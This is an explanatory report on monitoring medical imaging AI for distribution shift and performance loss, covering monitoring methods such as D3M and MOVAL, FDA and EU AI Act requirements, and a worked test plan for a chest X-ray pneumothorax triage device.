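The team also applied 30 image alterations, including blur, noise and brightness changes, to 2,000 X-rays. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. For the median alteration, only about 13% of the squared change in the representations lay in directions that could affect the five diagnoses under study.

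To test which signals predict harm, Badea and colleagues first measured harm as the rise in Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. For each signal, they fitted a line to predict this rise using nine types of alteration on one classifier, then tested it on the tenth type on the other classifier. The shift in average predicted probability gave an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always predicting the average harm. The representation signals did no better than always predicting the average.

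The result reversed for AUROC. Predictions from the shift in average probability had errors 63% larger than those of the simple average, while predictions from MMD on the representations had errors 43% smaller. A hospital that watches only predicted probabilities might therefore miss a loss of discrimination. Both classifiers were weak, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714. In a follow-up with two better networks, the representation monitor again raised alarms for all six harmless changes. This time, however, the representation signals also predicted Brier harm better than the simple average did. The best signal therefore depends on both the system and the kind of harm.

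### Looking for deterioration

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor designed to respond only when predictions are likely to get worse. The diagnostic model's last layer outputs a distribution over its scores, from which D3M can draw many alternative sets of predictions that all fit the training data reasonably well. These sets should mostly agree on familiar scans and diverge on scans where the model is unreliable.

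1. The software takes a batch of ordinary scans and records the model's usual predictions.
2. It draws many alternative sets of predictions and finds the set that disagrees most with the usual ones.
3. It repeats this for many ordinary batches to learn the normal range of the largest disagreement.
4. It raises an alarm if a new batch exceeds a level that only 10% of ordinary batches reach.

For example, if the most divergent set differs on 9 of 50 new scans, the disagreement is 18%. If only a tenth of ordinary batches reach 14%, the new batch triggers an alarm.

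Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on Camelyon pathology images from a new hospital, where the model's accuracy was known to fall. The table gives the share of batches that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron, also based on disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| MMD with a learned similarity | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| A variant of Mahalanobis distance | 16% | 40% | 89% |

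Detectron did better than D3M on small batches, but unlike D3M, it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune networks while the system is in use. D3M's results varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for batches of 10.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on harmless change using hospital records instead of images. A model trained on data from before 2018 predicted deaths within 14 days, and its performance hardly changed in later years. D3M raised few alarms, as intended. They also prove that D3M can distinguish harmful from harmless shifts under certain assumptions about the shift, but they did not test this on medical images. Disagreement can also miss a harmful shift when all the alternative predictions are wrong in the same way, a particular risk here because they share one encoder.

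### Estimating performance from confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate performance on unlabelled scans. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects the model's confidence on labelled scans from the original hospital, then applies the same correction to scans from a new hospital.

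Most earlier methods use one correction for all diagnoses, but models are often overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL therefore corrects each predicted diagnosis separately. Suppose that a model's "benign" predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, while its "melanoma" predictions have a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 70%. One of MOVAL's methods subtracts 5 points from the confidence of every benign prediction and adds 10 to every melanoma prediction. If a new clinic's scans yield 800 benign predictions with an average confidence of 92% and 200 melanoma predictions with 55%, the estimated accuracy is

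```
0.8 · (92% − 5%) + 0.2 · (55% + 10%) = 82.6%
```

The full tool averages three such methods and also estimates sensitivity, AUROC and Dice scores. The tests covered skin lesion photographs from seven other collections, heart, prostate and brain MRI from other scanners, two collections of everyday photographs, and many synthetic alterations. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true performance, in percentage points (hundredths for AUROC and Dice).

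| Task | Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions and everyday photographs | Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| The same | Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| The same | AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Outlining the heart | Dice | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Outlining the prostate and brain lesions | Dice | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The estimates of accuracy and of heart outlines are good enough to reveal a serious decline. The estimates of sensitivity are off by 16 points on average, which is too much for a clinic to tell whether it is missing more melanomas than before. That average includes everyday photographs with up to 100 classes, however, and the error may be smaller for skin lesions alone. The team also chose a different combination of methods for each task, which may have favoured MOVAL over competitors with a fixed design.

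MOVAL assumes that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy at both hospitals. No method can avoid assumptions of this kind, because a difference in labelling practice changes the accuracy but not the model's outputs. MOVAL is meant for changes in how the images were acquired. When the population or labelling practice has changed, Li and colleagues warn against relying on it and recommend checking a small labelled sample.

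### Confirming a loss with few labels

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for separate tests of whether the data have changed and whether performance has declined, a position they support partly with US regulators' guidance. The test for a decline starts from the assumption that

```
M_old − M_new ≤ τ
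```

where M is a measure such as accuracy and τ is the largest loss that doctors would accept. The hospital rejects this assumption only if labelled scans provide strong evidence of a greater loss. Testing for any loss at all would be less useful, because with enough labels even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how far the loss exceeds τ. Suppose a system was 90% accurate and a loss of 5 points is acceptable. If its accuracy has fallen to 70%, about 40 labelled scans give an 80% chance of detecting the problem, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If accuracy has fallen only to 80%, the hospital needs about 340. Labelling 40 scans after each alarm is feasible and would usually reveal a severe failure, but could miss a moderate one.

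Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for changes in the data, then for a decline in performance, and finally to identify the affected groups of patients. A hospital that labels scans only when the codes trigger an alarm would miss a change in labelling practice, because such a change doesn't alter the scans. The proposal therefore includes a test that compares scans together with their labels, so the hospital has to label some scans even when the codes are stable.

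Running many monitors at once makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even when nothing has changed. Running each test at the 0.25% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues point to procedures that instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms and remain valid when staff check the results repeatedly.

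## What regulators ask for before and after deployment

A company must show regulators that a diagnostic system works before selling it, and it remains responsible for the system's performance afterwards. Regulators in the United States and the European Union judge imaging AI mainly by its outputs. They expect makers to describe the encoder, but they don't require a test of how its representations respond to degraded scans.

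### The FDA's draft guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its most detailed recommendations for imaging AI are in the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). Even the final version will not be binding. The FDA uses "should" for recommendations and accepts other approaches that satisfy the law.

When fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, the FDA had still not finalized the draft after almost two years. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the FDA publishes if it has the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

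Much of the advice on distribution shift concerns the test data. The FDA recommends that test scans come from hospitals that supplied no development data, and that developers have no access to them. It considers a single test hospital generally inadequate and suggests that at least three hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. It also recommends that makers describe the scanners and imaging protocols, and process test scans only in ways that match real use. For example, removing blurred scans from the test set would hide the device's failures on them.

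Makers should also report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. Each subgroup needs a reasonable number of patients, but not enough for a conclusive result unless the maker makes a specific claim about that subgroup. For example, if a device detected disease in 16 of 20 diseased patients X-rayed on one brand of machine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to show whether the device works on that brand.

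For degraded scans, the FDA's draft guidance recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", to the extent that the risk justifies it. It doesn't specify which degradations to test, how severe they should be, or how much performance loss is acceptable, but an appendix gives shifted or rotated images, changes in light intensity and random noise as examples of changes that can affect an image classifier.

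In the same appendix, the FDA warns about quality control software that rejects poor images. It imagines two devices with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more images. Suppose that 100 patients have the disease. Device A rejects 20 of their images and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80, a sensitivity of 95%. Device B rejects 5 and detects the disease in 85 of the other 95, a sensitivity of 89%. If rejected images count as missed cases, A's sensitivity falls to 76%, below B's 85%. The FDA recommends this worst-case calculation because the rejected images may be difficult cases rather than bad scans.

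After a device goes on sale, the FDA recommends that makers monitor its performance and anything that might reduce it, including changes in patients, disease prevalence and input data. It accepts that these changes do not always endanger patients, which fits the harmless alarms that Badea and colleagues produced. The FDA does not generally require a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but it can require one for a new type of device or as a condition of approving a high-risk device. By law, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not lead to an event that anyone recognises as reportable. In September 2025 the agency asked for advice on measuring performance in real use, as Malek describes in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World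 Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### Planned updates and third-party encoders

Updating a device can require a new submission to the FDA. With a predetermined change control plan, a maker can make updates that the FDA has reviewed in advance without a new submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. For example, a maker could plan to recalibrate its device at each hospital and state how many labelled scans it will use and which results would make it abandon the change. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and according to the National Law Review, the current version dates from 18 August 2025.

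A device can also change when an outside supplier retrains the encoder it uses. A probe fitted to the old version can then fail even though the scans have not changed. The FDA raised this problem for generative AI in August 2026, in a discussion paper that accompanies the web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

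Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, even if the foundation model comes from another company. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests voluntary "master files", in which suppliers would give the agency information about their models. Device makers could refer to these files in their own submissions with the supplier's permission.

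The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that this would be easy, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade for other devices. The proposals would cover software that drafts a radiology report, but apparently not a frozen encoder with a linear probe, because the paper defines generative AI as models that produce synthetic content and a probe outputs only a probability. A maker that uses such an encoder still depends on its supplier in the same way.

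### European Union duties and dates

Two EU laws cover imaging AI. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, already applies and requires software to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use. Makers need clinical evidence and must keep collecting information on performance after sale. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for accuracy and has no rules specific to neural networks.

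Article 15 of the AI Act also requires "high-risk" systems to have a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that is appropriate to their purpose and consistent throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the maker measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and must resist deliberate manipulation, including adversarial perturbations. Noise from an aging scanner plausibly counts as a fault in the surroundings, but Article 15 doesn't list image degradations or define an appropriate level of robustness.

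The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In 2026 the EU amended the timetable, partly to allow time for technical standards that would make such duties more specific. The European Parliament, which adopted the amendment by 423 votes to 57, lists two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, including medical devices.

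The EU has since published the amendment, and the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms both dates.

Manufacturers' associations had asked for a single set of rules under the device regulation. Lawmakers rejected this, so makers will have to satisfy both laws, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves may be exempt from the high-risk duties, but software that helps diagnose disease normally needs an independent assessment. The rules could still change. Before the amendment passed, the certification company DQS, in *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, described a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department to take AI medical devices out of the high-risk category.

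### Outputs and representations

Under the FDA draft, makers should describe the model's architecture and features. If they used a pretrained model, they should also state where it came from and which data its developers trained it on. The draft's sections on data, model development, validation, monitoring and cybersecurity include no test of internal representations. The AI Act's documentation rules also require makers to describe pretrained components. Neither document requires them to measure the encoder's sensitivity.

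The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is the most explicit on this point. According to a passage quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency would evaluate the final device as users receive it, not the foundation model or another component on its own.

Regulators would struggle to justify a pass mark for representations because the evidence that a representation's sensitivity predicts reliability at new hospitals is weak. Makers can still submit representation tests as supporting evidence, and a plan to detect shifts in input data could include a monitor based on latent codes. The FDA's cybersecurity section also recommends protection against manipulated inputs. Mathematical limits on how far a code can move could help with this once researchers can prove them for realistic encoders.

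### A test plan for one chest X-ray device

The example device checks frontal chest X-rays of adults for pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. A linear probe on a frozen encoder outputs a probability for each X-ray, and the device moves those with probabilities above a fixed threshold to the top of the radiologist's list. The plan below follows the FDA's recommendations where they exist, but the severities of image degradation and the pass marks are illustrative. A real manufacturer would take the severities from the equipment limits in its instructions for use and would need to justify the pass marks clinically.

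The maker first freezes the software version and writes down every test and its pass mark. It then obtains X-rays from hospitals whose data were not used to train the device or pretrain its encoder. This rules out the public chest X-ray collections used to train many encoders. Three radiologists label the X-rays without seeing the device's results.

To check whether the device uses chest tubes as a shortcut, the maker tests it on X-rays with a pneumothorax, all from patients without a tube, and on X-rays without a pneumothorax, some from patients who still have a tube after the lung has re-expanded. If the device has learned to recognise tubes instead of pneumothorax, it will miss many cases in the first group and raise false alarms on the X-rays that show a tube in the second.

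The main requirement is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity exceeds 80%. Suppose the maker tests 50 patients with pneumothorax at each of six hospitals, and the device detects 48, 47, 46, 45, 42 and 36. That is 264 out of 300, or 88%. If the maker pools all the patients, the interval runs from 84% to 91%, and the device passes.

But the pooled interval ignores the variation between hospitals, which matters for predicting performance at a new hospital. If the maker treats each of the six hospitals' results as one data point, the interval for average sensitivity runs from 79% to 97%, and the device fails. Spreading the same 300 patients over twelve hospitals with similar variation would raise the lower end to about 82%. The plan therefore uses twelve hospitals, eight American and four European, each with 25 patients who have a pneumothorax and 100 who do not. The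 hospitals should include large and small ones, several brands of machine, and fixed and portable X-ray units.

| Measure | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Average sensitivity over the hospitals | Lower end of the 95% interval above 80% |
| Average specificity over the hospitals | Lower end of the 95% interval above 85% |
| Calibration error over all hospitals | At most 5 percentage points |
| Sensitivity at any one hospital | Investigation if below 75% |
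| Loss of sensitivity for each degradation within the stated limits | Upper end of the 95% interval below 5 percentage points |

One patient in five in this test has a pneumothorax, far more than in ordinary practice, so the manufacturer has to weight the results to match the real prevalence before computing calibration error.

### Choosing the degradations

Severities should be in units that a hospital can check. Digital X-ray machines report a deviation index, which compares the exposure at the detector with its target:

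```
deviation index = 10 · log₁₀( measured exposure / target exposure )
```

An index of −3 means half the target exposure, and −6 means a quarter. X-rays arrive at the detector at random, so noise relative to the signal grows as exposure falls. If the original relative noise is s and the exposure falls to a fraction q, the maker has to add noise with a relative standard deviation of

```
added noise = s · √( 1/q − 1 )
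```

For half the exposure, the added noise equals s, and for a quarter it is 1.73 times s. The formula leaves out noise from the detector's electronics, which matters more at low exposures. The maker should add the noise to the raw detector data, because the machine's later processing changes both noise and contrast. The Rician noise in CRS-Bench would be a poor choice here because it arises in MRI.

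Motion blur smears the image by a distance equal to the speed of the tissue times the exposure time. At 50 mm per second, a 40-millisecond exposure produces a 2 mm smear, which covers about 14 pixels on a detector with pixels 0.14 mm wide. If the software then shrinks a 350 mm wide image to 518 pixels for the encoder, the smear covers only about 3 pixels. A maker who applied a 14-pixel smear after shrinking the image would simulate a movement of almost 1 cm.

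| Degradation | Setting within the stated limits | Setting beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | Deviation index −3 | Deviation index −6 |
| Motion | 2 mm smear | 5 mm smear |
| JPEG compression | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 50 |
| Top of the lungs cut off | 5 mm | 20 mm |

The last degradation is included because air often collects at the top of the lung when a patient is upright. Within the limits, the device must meet the 5-point rule, and rejecting an X-ray from a patient with pneumothorax counts as a missed case. Beyond the limits, the device should reject the X-ray, and the maker reports how often the device does so and how many errors it makes on the X-rays it accepts.

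Comparing each degraded X-ray with its undegraded original makes small losses easier to measure. Suppose that, among 300 patients, the device misses 10 at half exposure that it detected in the originals, and detects 4 that it had missed. The net loss is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 4.4, so the device passes. If the maker had tested the two exposures on separate groups of 300 patients, the interval would have been from a gain of 3.4 to a loss of 7.4, and the device would have failed.

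Running several degradation tests doesn't make it easier for a bad device to pass, because the device has to pass all four. But a good device becomes more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. The maker should account for this when choosing the number of patients.

The maker can also repeat the low-exposure test with ten different noise patterns per X-ray. For repeated measurements, the FDA suggests reporting the standard deviation of the score, both directly and as a percentage of the average. If one patient's scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second figure is 12.5%. If those scores are normally distributed and the device's threshold is 0.45, noise alone would cause it to flag this patient about 16% of the time.

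Simulations do not reproduce every difference between two manufacturers' machines, so the maker can also X-ray a phantom, an artificial chest, on many machines without exposing a patient to radiation. The FDA accepts phantom and simulated data in repeatability studies. A phantom keeps the anatomy fixed while the real equipment changes, but it represents only one chest, and its images may differ from the patient images used to train the encoder.

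### Where a representation test adds information

A degraded copy of an X-ray has the same diagnosis as the original, so the maker can test the device's outputs on it without labelling any more X-rays. Measuring how far the representation moves therefore saves no labelling and cannot replace the output test. The measurement can help with four other tasks, none of which needs a pass mark for sensitivity.

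If sensitivity is low at one hospital, the maker can train a new probe on representations from that hospital and test it on other patients there. If the new probe works well, the encoder has kept the necessary detail and the original probe caused the low sensitivity. The maker needs several hundred more labelled X-rays for this, since 25 patients with pneumothorax are too few to fit a probe with hundreds of weights.

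If the device misses small pneumothoraces, the maker can compare probes trained on the whole-image summary with probes trained on individual patches. Better results from the patch probes would suggest that the device needs a different pooling method.

To detect software changes, the maker stores the representations of 200 fixed X-rays and recomputes them after every installation or update. The new representations should match the stored ones except for tiny rounding differences. A larger difference means that the encoder or the preprocessing has changed, and the device should stop until the maker has investigated. This check would be one of the technical controls that the FDA asks about. Comparing only the device's probabilities could miss a change in directions of the representation that the current probe doesn't use but a later probe might.

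Before a new hospital starts to use the device, staff can judge whether the external test results apply there by encoding a few hundred of the hospital's X-rays and measuring their distance from the development data. If the distance is greater than for any of the twelve test hospitals, the results are weak evidence about the new hospital, and staff should label a local sample before using the device. A small distance doesn't guarantee good performance, since labelling practice may still differ.

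### The first months of use

Each new hospital runs the device for the first month without showing its results to radiologists, so their reports provide independent labels with little extra work. If 3% of X-rays show an untreated pneumothorax, a random sample of 40 would contain only about one case, so staff should search the reports for positive cases. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would find about 45 in a month. Staff should also check a random sample of negative reports, because radiologists sometimes miss a pneumothorax.

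After the silent month, radiologists see the device's flags, which may influence their reports. Each month, staff therefore give a small sample of scans to a radiologist who cannot see the flags. They give a larger sample whenever the monitor of incoming scans raises an alarm.

The maker's change control plan could let it recalibrate the probabilities or adjust the threshold at each hospital within fixed limits. If the maker replaced the encoder, which is a much larger change, it would have to refit the probe and repeat the whole test, preferably with some new hospitals, because its developers will already have learned from the results at the first twelve.
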